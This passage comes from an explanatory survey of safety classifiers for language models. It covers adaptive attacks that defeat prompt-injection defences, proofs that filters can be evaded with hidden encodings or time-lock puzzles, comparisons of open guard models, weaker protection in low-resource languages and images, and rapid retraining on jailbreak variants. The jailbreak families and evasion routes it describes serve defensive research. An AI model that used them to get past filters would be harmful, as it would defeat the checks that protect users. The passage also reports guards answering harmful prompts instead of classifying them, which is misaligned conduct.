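| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden tests that an injected instruction should disrupt | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; the other also failed |

Known attacks from one fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that used extra instructions, and 2% of the time against one of the specially trained models. The adaptive attacks raised these rates to over 95%.

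The results for filters are limited in scope, since all four filters screened for prompt injection and at least three were small models. The automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and a company can keep that score secret. But the human competitors had only limited feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a real attacker would need. The researchers still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

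Nasr and colleagues did not retest the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM or erase-and-check, but their results are a good reason to read the 2023 figures narrowly. SmoothLLM's reduction from 98% to below 1% was measured against one attack program, and is weak evidence of how well the defence would hold up against someone who has studied it and can write in plain English. Jain and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks and found them surprisingly weak, but warned that better search methods might change this. According to Nasr and colleagues, automated searches that follow a model's gradients (calculations of how small changes in the input would affect the output) are still unreliable. Attackers have largely got around this by having language models propose and revise readable prompts.

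A high attack success rate shows that a defence is weak, but a low rate is informative only if the testers knew how the defence worked and made a serious effort to design attacks for it.

### Theoretical limits

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges text by its meaning can be complete, however well it is trained. Part of their argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in some forbidden way. No filter can therefore correctly identify all malicious code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Antivirus software faces much the same problem and is still useful.

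Their argument about output filters applies to texts of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests, that the user may know how to decode it, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful. For any innocent-looking answer, some code would turn it into a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer cannot determine which code the user has in mind, so it must either block everything or allow everything.

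This proof concerns perfect filtering and makes demanding assumptions. In practice, the user usually has to explain the code to the model, and an input classifier can be trained to detect that explanation, as Anthropic later did. Glukhov and colleagues also state that the proof does not cover filters that process the prompt and response together.

Such a filter would still have trouble detecting a task split into harmless-looking parts across separate conversations, but a novice may not know how to divide the task and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling access and monitoring users, as in computer security.

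Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study prompt filters that have less computing power than the model they protect, as most do. Their proof that such filters can be evaded uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time would solve it and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter could not detect that the prompt contained a puzzle.

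The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also uses a model built specially to solve them, and Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour is contrived. The result therefore shows that no method can produce a fast, reliable prompt filter for every possible model, but not that this attack would work on Claude or ChatGPT.

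In this construction, an output filter could still catch the answer if it was openly harmful. Ball and colleagues have a separate proof for output filters, which applies even when the filter has access to both prompt and response and has more computing time than the model. The proof assumes a malicious model and a definition of harm under which harmful answers cannot be distinguished from safe ones. They note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Filtering outputs on a narrow subject is probably between these two cases in difficulty, since an expert can recognise many dangerous laboratory instructions but not every harmful use of an innocent-looking one.

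Neither paper rules out detectors that read the main model's activations. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, and Glukhov and colleagues do not analyse methods that use those internals. If a model has to decode a hidden request before acting on it, the decoded request may well leave a trace in the activations. A detector could look for that trace without repeating the model's work, though Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee the detector would find it.

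## Open guard models for deployers, December 2023 to 2026

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model often can't train its own filter. Until late 2023, it could send text to a moderation service such as OpenAI's or Perspective, but it could not change the service's categories or retrain the underlying model. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a filter that companies could download, run and modify. Many other guard models followed. By September 2026, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) had collected 35 openly released guards for testing.

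### How Llama Guard works

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to classify conversations. Each time it runs, it receives a text with four parts. This is an example from the paper:

| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the chatbot's messages for unsafe content |
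| Categories | Violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning and so on, each with a description of what is and isn't allowed |
| Conversation | A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo |
| Output format | "Safe" or "unsafe", then the codes of any violated categories |

Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning. If the task is to check the user's message instead, it outputs "safe", because the question breaks no rule. The verdict is a single token, so the deployer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it.

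Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers trained the model on three-quarters of them. The researchers wanted it to judge each text only by the categories in its input, so they randomly left out some categories during training. In some examples, they removed the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe".

As a result, deployers could partly change the policy without retraining. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with two to four examples of each OpenAI category added. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service scored 0.764, but the labels there followed the taxonomy Llama Guard was trained on.

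### More labels than safe and unsafe

Deployers could not use Meta's guard to check whether a chatbot was refusing too much. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a program), a refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless, so a harm label doesn't distinguish them. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, therefore trained a guard that separately labels harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

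WildGuard's developers compared guards by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and is low if either is low. WildGuard scored 92.8 out of 100 at detecting refusals. Llama Guard 2 scored 64.1 when the researchers counted every safe response as a refusal, and a list of refusal phrases scored 71.0. WildGuard's training data also included harmful and harmless requests rewritten with jailbreak tactics from real conversations, so jailbreak phrasing alone was not a reliable sign of harm. In the developers' test, adding WildGuard to a chatbot cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

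NVIDIA released its Aegis guard in "defensive" and "permissive" versions to suit deployers who wanted different levels of strictness. Google's ShieldGemma came in several sizes, the smallest of which covers four categories of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 4 still returns a plain verdict and a list of categories, but it also accepts images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content that some deployers would block and others would allow. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers found such cases by training pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model in each pair stricter than the other. They labelled a text controversial when the two models disagreed about it. A deployer can treat this label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). One version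 of Qwen3Guard classifies a response token by token as the main model writes it.

The best mode depends on the test. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from the Aegis collection, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's test set. Its reported average of 90.0 on seven English prompt tests uses the better mode for each test. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. A deployer who doesn't yet know which mode suits its users should expect a score closer to 86 than to 90.

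### Supplying the policy at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies text according to a policy that the deployer writes in ordinary language. The model reads the policy alongside the text, writes out its reasoning and gives a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested this with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. This measure is demanding, because a model with an independent 90% chance of being right about each policy would get seven out of seven right less than half the time.

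These are some of the main designs:

| Guard | Parameters | Labels | Languages | Licence or availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | Safe or unsafe, 6 categories | English | Weights public |
| WildGuard (2024) | 7 billion | Harmful prompt, harmful response, refusal | Mainly English | Weights and training data public |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 billion | Safe or unsafe, 14 categories | Several | Commercial use allowed |
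| Qwen3Guard (2025) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe, 9 categories | 119 | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | 20 or 120 billion | Set by the deployer's policy | Tested in 14, but only as a chatbot | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026) | 4 billion | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 12 | NVIDIA open model licence |

A guard trained on a fixed policy can be more accurate if the developer has enough suitable data. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. But a guard trained on someone else's categories may do badly on the deployer's. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a guard for the gaming platform Roblox, reports that some guards that did well on public tests scored below 30% F1 on Roblox's more detailed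 categories. Roblox designed the test with those categories, so it probably favours the company's guard.

Giving new rules to a guard built around fixed categories sometimes helps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 with its own categories and then with the benchmark's. With false positives limited to 10%, the share of harmful cases it caught rose from 83% to 89% on tasks split into smaller parts, but only from 49% to 52% on prompt injection. A guard designed for policies supplied at run time may not need much specialist training. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 88.2% accuracy on such policies for its 4-billion-parameter guard. Gemma 4, a much larger general model with no training as a guard, scored 88.8%.

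Policies supplied at run time are easier to change, because editing a document is much quicker than collecting examples and retraining a model. The deployer still has to test the result.

Much of these guards' delay comes from writing out their reasoning. Llama Guard also reads its categories at run time, but can give its verdict in one token. *LPG* (2026) found that guards that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower. OpenAI has faster classifiers choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs it in the background so that users don't have to wait. A detailed policy can also add work, even when the guard writes no reasoning. For example, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral, a new guard with 3 billion parameters, by running it once for each of ten harm labels.

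Several guard models released in 2026 are designed to combine a flexible policy with a quick verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives its verdict in the first token and an explanation only if the deployer wants one. AdaGuard's developers trained it to choose which policies to reason about. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which OpenRouter's *nemotron 3.5 content safety* dates to June 2026, lets the deployer turn reasoning on or off. It also accepts custom policies, according to labindex's *nemotron 3.5 content safety*. By contrast, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained to follow one written set of rules. The smaller version of this guard has 0.8 billion parameters.

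### Independent comparisons

Two studies by researchers who had built none of the guards they tested reached quite different results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Most of the harmful prompts were published jailbreaks, and most of the harmless ones came from ordinary chatbot conversations. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English texts, mostly sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection.

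| Guard | Young: harmful flagged | Young: harmless flagged | Harsh and colleagues: harmful flagged | Harsh and colleagues: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion in the first study, 4 billion in the second) | 82% | 9% | 84% | 46% |
| WildGuard | 78% | 8% | 74% | 33% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8 billion) | 45% | 10% | 77% | 31% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 45% | 6% | 45% | 12% |
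| Llama Guard (version 3, then version 4) | 22% | 3% | 33% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the recall and precision that Harsh and colleagues report. A chart in the same paper implies even higher false positive rates for every guard listed except Qwen3Guard.

Qwen3Guard's false positive rate of 46% comes from a test in which all the harmless texts were sentence openings that Perspective had scored at 0.5 or below for toxicity and similar qualities. Many scored close to that cutoff, so the rate doesn't imply that Qwen3Guard would block nearly half of ordinary questions. With a cutoff of 0.3, 90.6% of the whole test set would have counted as unsafe, and with 0.7, only 24.5%. The researchers also treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. Treating it as safe would have reduced the share of harmful texts it caught from 84% to 47%, but raised the share of flagged texts that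 were harmful from 69% to 89%.

Llama Guard 4 missed two-thirds of the harmful texts and gpt-oss-safeguard missed three-quarters, so Harsh and colleagues conclude that the larger guards are dangerously permissive. But Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts and only 12% of the profane ones. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping with violence may not mind if the filter misses profanity.

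The same guard can appear too strict in one study and too lenient in another. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content, whereas in Young's test they mostly missed harmful prompts. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference. When Young tried seven versions of the instructions on the smallest ShieldGemma, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by about one percentage point.

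Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's did so in 13.6% of its responses. A user would see such an answer only if the surrounding software passed it on, but the deployer would still lack a usable classification.

A deployer could also use a general model as a filter. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general models with four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmless. The guard models flagged fewer harmless items, but several missed more harm outside the categories they were built for. One general model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items.

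*Exstill* (2026) reports a larger test, with 72,229 items in six languages. Two Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless content, while a new guard built by the paper's team flagged 9.8%. The team was testing its own guard, which is a reason for caution until someone else repeats the test.

### Why scores fall on unfamiliar data

Developers and benchmark creators define harm differently. Qwen3Guard's categories include false political information and copyright violations, which Llama Guard's original six do not. They also disagree about when to block a borderline question. According to the Qwen report, some tests allow such questions because the main model may answer them safely, while others require the filter to stop them first. A guard that follows one approach will appear to make errors on a test that follows the other. Matching category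 names doesn't resolve these differences. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine datasets and relabelled everything because translating the old labels directly introduced errors.

A test can be too easy for a guard model if it resembles the model's training data. WildGuard was trained on part of the Aegis training set, and its own test set came from the same process that generated much of its training data. Its training data therefore included examples similar to the test questions, though not necessarily the questions themselves.

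Young tried to measure this effect with 145 new prompts, nearly all meant to be harmful and many framed as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that it may have been trained on the published prompts, but says this is unproven. The new prompts were also less explicit, and some would be harmful only if the person asking was lying about who they were, which a guard can't detect from the text.

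Young's comparison exaggerates the drop for guards that rarely flag anything. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the published prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but the published set included about 500 harmless prompts, and the guard correctly passed nearly all of them. It caught between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets, so there is no clear sign that the new ones were harder for it. The harmless prompts don't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because it caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the published set.

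Some apparent errors by guard models are mistakes in the labels. Rao and colleagues had three people judge each item in WildGuard's test set and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 for refusals, but only 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. HaloGuard's developers rechecked 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with a benchmark. They concluded that many apparent misses were harmless texts that cautious annotators had labelled harmful, while most of the apparent false alarms were real errors by the guard. But they judged these cases by their own rules, so what they counted as labelling errors could also be differences in policy.

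## What classifiers miss: languages, images and audio, specialist subjects

Most of the tests described so far used English text about familiar harms such as insults and violence. Classifiers tend to do worse when a request is in another language, when part of it is an image or a recording, or when only a specialist could tell whether it is dangerous.

### Languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in the language that worked best for the attack. An attacker who could try all four low-resource languages (those with little training text) succeeded with 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for four high-resource languages. In two of the low-resource languages, about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies were nonsense or otherwise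 unclear, so its weak command of those languages gave some accidental protection.

That experiment tested GPT-4 as a whole, and probably mostly its refusal training. More recent chatbots seem to do better. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages were only slightly weaker than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The models and languages differed from those in the 2023 experiment, so comparing the two results doesn't give a precise measure of the improvement.

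Guard models have a similar gap. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained a guard for 17 languages and compared it with others on an English collection, a translated version, and a code-switched version, which mixes languages within one text. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | English | Translated | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 88 | 83 | 85 |
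| Aegis, defensive version | 84 | 75 | 80 |
| MD-Judge | 83 | 43 | 74 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67 | 62 | 67 |

The guards handled code-switched text better than fully translated text, perhaps because enough English remained for them to recognise. But on a second collection, designed as an attack, MD-Judge's score fell from 91 in English to 50 on code-switched text.

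An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard is missing harm or blocking harmless text. Llama Guard 3's main problem is missed harm. When *SingGuard* (2026) tested it on PolyGuard's multilingual prompts, 96% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, but it caught only 58% of the harmful prompts. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers helped adapt into 28 languages, it caught 29%.

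Other guards both miss more harm and flag more harmless actions, though sometimes the difference is slight. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters that watch over AI agents, which are models that use software tools. Five small general models working as guards caught about one percentage point less harm outside English. In the low-resource languages, they also flagged 0.9 percentage points more harmless actions. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, did not change noticeably in any language. Many individual verdicts can change even when the average barely does. One of the small guards gave a different verdict on about 11% of cases in Swahili and Amharic.

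Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guards, on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The tests include pairs of sentences that use the same slur or swearword, once as an attack and once harmlessly. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did not separate harmful from harmless sentences as well as an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but results for Arabic and Hindi in Latin script stayed close to chance, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

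Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reporting only false positives. A filter that barely works in a language may flag almost nothing in it, and the low false positive rate would then make the filter look very fair to that language's users.

### Translated tests and local harms

Most multilingual tests are translations of English ones. This makes languages easy to compare, but the questions still reflect what worries English speakers. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 safeguards on three sets of prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages, each with an English version. The first set came from English benchmarks, and fluent speakers corrected the machine translations. Native speakers wrote the second set about local topics. The third asked for content encouraging things that people in a particular country should not do. The table gives areas under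 the precision-recall curve, out of 100, with the English version first:

| Guard | Translated prompts | Native-written prompts | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 94 / 91 | 96 / 95 | 55 / 46 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93 / 85 | 95 / 85 | 46 / 32 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88 / 78 | 95 / 86 | 46 / 40 |

On average, safeguards scored 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English on each set. Local taboos lowered scores much more, by about 36 points in both English and the local languages. A safeguard that processes Thai perfectly could therefore still miss content that is offensive or illegal in Thailand.

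The 36-point drop somewhat overstates the problem. Random guessing scores higher on this measure when more of the prompts are harmful, and the third set contained many "sensitive" prompts, which the researchers counted as safe. Human annotators also disagreed more about these prompts than about general ones, for example over whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe.

Laws also differ between countries. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract rules from 17 regional regulatory documents and write test questions in 13 language settings without translation. Native speakers agreed with the labels about 82% of the time, so some of a classifier's apparent errors may be disputable. The test also leaves out the least-resourced languages.

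A model can be less safe in English than in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared translated prompts with versions that named local groups and institutions, and found that English results did not predict results in other languages. The Llama model it tested failed most often in English.

### Remedies for the language gap

The simplest remedy is to translate everything into English before classifying it, as *X-Guard* (2025) does. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, this guard lost 3 points on prompts translated from English and 11 on prompts written by native speakers, possibly because local expressions are harder to translate into English than text that was originally English. The evidence is weak because it comes from one guard.

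Translation also can't help a filter that would miss the English version. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected mixed-language prompts that people in the Global South had written to get harmful pictures from image generators. ShieldGemma let through more than 90% of them whether or not the researchers translated the non-English parts. Only about 2% got through in their original form but were flagged when translated into English.

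Developers can instead translate the training data. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.47 million translated examples and 0.43 million from real conversations. A version trained only on translations scored 85 on their own translated test, compared with 65 for one trained only on real conversations. On outside multilingual tests, both scored just under 75. Translations therefore work well, but a translated test exaggerates their advantage. PolyGuard caught only 46% of toxic Thai tweets in another collection, although Thai was one of its training languages.

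The same caution applies to the result that Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0*. Their guard has only 0.8 billion parameters and scored 83.1 on responses in 17 languages, 5 points above the best rival in their comparison. But they trained it on PolyGuard's data and tested it on PolyGuard's benchmark, and both draw on translations of the same English collection.

Training on local data can make up for a classifier's small size. According to *AfriGuard* (2026), a 270-million-parameter classifier fine-tuned for African languages was competitive with the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma across ten of them, though scores were still higher in English. A smaller model also costs less to run, which matters where computing power is scarce. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples set in Southeast Asia and reports the best results so far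 on a test of local norms, though the developers made the comparison themselves.

Adding an instruction to consider local norms is easy, but it helps only if the model has learned those norms. When Tasawong and colleagues added this instruction, a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text improved by 7 points on local-language prompts about taboos, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse.

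Some of the knowledge that classifiers lack may already be in the main model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models that answered harmful requests in low-resource languages. The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in all 23 languages tested, usually with an area under the ROC curve above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal was weaker in low-resource languages, so a detector with one threshold for every language would probably miss more harmful prompts in those languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language might catch some of them, if the developer has enough examples in each.

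The gap has narrowed for widely spoken languages and for harms that are much the same everywhere, but the evidence of progress is weaker for local norms, mixed scripts and languages with little data.

### Images

A harmless question can become dangerous when paired with a photograph, such as one of a bottle of bleach. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts whose unsafe meaning is clear only from the text and image together. It also tested two models on text-only versions of the prompts, and both were more likely to misunderstand the combined versions and answer them unsafely. Separate text and image filters could each pass their half of such a prompt, so a classifier has to check both together.

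Many earlier tests did not measure this ability. *VLSBench* (2024) points out that the text in these tests often described what was harmful in the image. For example, a question paired with a picture of a gun would mention the gun. A text filter could therefore do well without processing the image.

In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks on vision-language models succeeded more often when the text stated the harmful intent (47%) than when the image carried it (32%). Pictures combined with written words succeeded nearly twice as often as pictures alone. The models may have understood the plain pictures less well, in which case better vision could make these attacks more successful. These figures measure the models' own refusals, without a separate guard.

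Newer guards can read images, and this needn't make them worse at text. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that its guard, which reads both text and images, has an F1 of 84.9 on text, the same as the much larger, text-only gpt-oss-safeguard. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a family of guards that accept text, images, video and audio in any combination. Neither design guarantees that a guard will recognise harm that arises only from combining different types of input, so such guards need testing on prompts like those in *MSTS*.

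Image generators need a filter on the finished picture as well as on the request. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) showed why, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for harmful content. The researchers taught a model an obscure phrase for feet and then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The model still drew feet when the request used the obscure phrase. A text filter could fail in the same way, but a filter on the picture would not depend on the wording.

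The quality of image filters varies widely. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the decisions of three filters with human labels on 400 generated images. The filter built for the image generator Stable Diffusion agreed with people on 59% of them, a research classifier on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%. The moderation service's result is encouraging, but it still got about one image in nine wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms. *UnsafeBench* (2024), an earlier test on 10,000 real and generated images, concluded that existing classifiers were not effective enough.

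### Speech

Developers can filter speech by transcribing it and giving the transcript to a text classifier. Transcription loses emphasis, background sounds and clues to the speaker's age, and it adds errors. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that even fairly accurate transcripts could change a safety verdict. Giving a model the recording helped mainly when the sound itself contained relevant information, and sometimes made the verdicts less consistent. The recordings were synthetic speech, so natural conversations may cause other problems.

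*AudioGuard* (2026) combines a text classifier for the transcript with a separate detector for voices and other sounds. The text classifier correctly classified 94% of the speech in its developers' benchmark and 86% in an outside collection. The sound detector did much better than general audio models on every part of the developers' benchmark. Using two specialised detectors looks promising, but this evidence comes from the team that built them.

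### Specialist subjects

A general guard usually has a broad category for weapons or cybercrime, but the category doesn't define where legitimate work ends. As Lenin and colleagues note, a security engineer may ask how an attack works in order to prevent it, and a historian may ask about chemical attacks in the First World War. Dangerous answers can use the same vocabulary as harmless ones, and are often dangerous because they are specific and usable. For example, an answer to an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity could turn into instructions for making a poison.

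*CyberDualEval* (2026) makes this distinction explicit for software vulnerabilities by dividing each of 430 tasks into three stages: explaining the flaw, producing a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real, and writing a working exploit. A proof of concept might only make a program crash, which helps a developer confirm the bug without giving an attacker much more. But public code repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn to confuse the two.

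Even perfect labels for these stages wouldn't settle every case, because the same proof of concept could help one person repair a system and another attack it. Account checks therefore still matter.

Labelling also takes expertise. When Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each text in a sample of ordinary texts, agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though the categories of harm were general ones. Judging laboratory protocols takes specialist knowledge, which adding more non-specialists would not provide.

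In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), biomedical training helped a small biosecurity filter mainly to avoid blocking harmless biology. The filter, which started from a model trained on biomedical text, blocked 98.9% of the harmful prompts in the researchers' benchmark. A second filter, trained on the same examples but starting from a general language model, reduced harmful answers just as well. However, the chatbot it guarded did far worse on an ordinary biology exam, presumably because the filter blocked so many of the questions.

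When the researchers disguised harmful requests as legitimate research, the specialist filter's detection rate fell to 92.0%. This is still high, but it may fall further against attackers who adapt their requests to evade the filter.

Few public tests have measured how general-purpose classifiers handle questions written by biologists or chemists, but there is more evidence about whole chatbots. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices using models often matched or outperformed experts on computer-based dual-use biology tasks, and that safeguards did not meaningfully stop them. Developers may have deliberately allowed many of these tasks because scientists need them. The result therefore shows that novices could get substantial help, but not that a filter failed to block what its policy prohibited.

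Expert-written rules can make the boundary more precise. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each narrow kind of harm with the legitimate uses most easily confused with it, such as arson with fire investigation, and generates training examples of both. Its rules leave less room for harmless exceptions on chemical and biological weapons than on drugs or fraud. Guards can also apply unfamiliar written policies quite well. In the test reported in *Shieldstral*, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1 and Shieldstral reached 91.3. The test did not separately measure performance on rules that require specialist knowledge, where a guard could interpret the policy correctly and still misjudge the science.

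The clearest sign of progress in biology is that Anthropic's filter blocked fewer requests after the August update for Fable 5, but this is an improvement only if the filter still catches dangerous requests.

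## Updating a filter from a few observed jailbreaks, from 2024

Attackers have publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that developers respond quickly to new jailbreaks rather than count on a filter that never fails. Developers would watch for new jailbreaks, have a language model write many variants of each one, and retrain the filter on those variants before much harm was done. Writing the variants, which the researchers call jailbreak proliferation, is meant to help the filter block a whole family of related attacks, since an attacker can easily reword a single blocked prompt.

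### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six families of attack. In one, a language model keeps revising a prompt until it works. The others hide the request inside another task, ask the model to relax its rules, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, escalate gradually over a conversation, or encode the request. The researchers also prepared an altered version of each attack for testing only. For example, they gave the filter encoded requests in two codes and tested it on a third.

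The defender started with as few as one successful jailbreak from each family. A language model, Llama 3.1, summarised the strategy in the example and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per family. Some of the results were poor. In one, a request about explosives turned into a question about building a household warning device. The researchers combined the variants with ordinary questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared five ways of using them:

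| Method | What the update changes | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | The weights of a guard model, Llama Guard 2 | Best on both familiar attacks and unseen variants |
| Text patterns | A list of patterns, written by a language model, that block any matching prompt | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of each prompt | Also much weaker on unseen variants |
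| Guard with examples | The guard's input, which now includes the five most similar known attacks | Lost less on unseen variants than the previous two |
| Defence prompt | A reminder of the rules, added to the user's prompt | Gained little from the generated variants |

With one example per attack family, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over three chatbots. At those rates, a familiar attack that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time, and an unseen variant about 3%. Success rates fell further when the defender saw more examples.

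Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers trained the guard on copies of the one observed jailbreak, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both tests. When they made 1,000 attempts to write variants, the rate was about 1.3%. Using the strongest available model to write the variants, instead of the weakest, reduced successful attacks by about 40%, although results did not improve steadily with model strength.

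All five methods made the chatbots refuse more harmless questions. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned guard, whose threshold the researchers had set to keep refusals on the training data at their earlier level. But the harmless questions used for training and testing all came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have partly learned what WildChat questions look like. The increase might be larger on a service with different users.

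Anthropic tried the method on attacks that people had written. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier tests of its classifiers, sorted them by date, and trained a filter on variants of the first half. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to real use because the later prompts could contain ideas that nobody had planned as variants. But the people who wrote them were attacking an older filter, so the result doesn't show how well the new filter would stop people trying to get past it.

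The update also raised the filter's false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably lower this rate.

### How long the gap stays open

In these experiments, the researchers gave the defender successful jailbreaks to learn from, but a company has to find them first. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if the check is too slow to block it. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic uses slower monitoring classifiers, along with reports from paid testers and from firms that watch public forums and black markets. Attackers may also reveal themselves by trying a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous.

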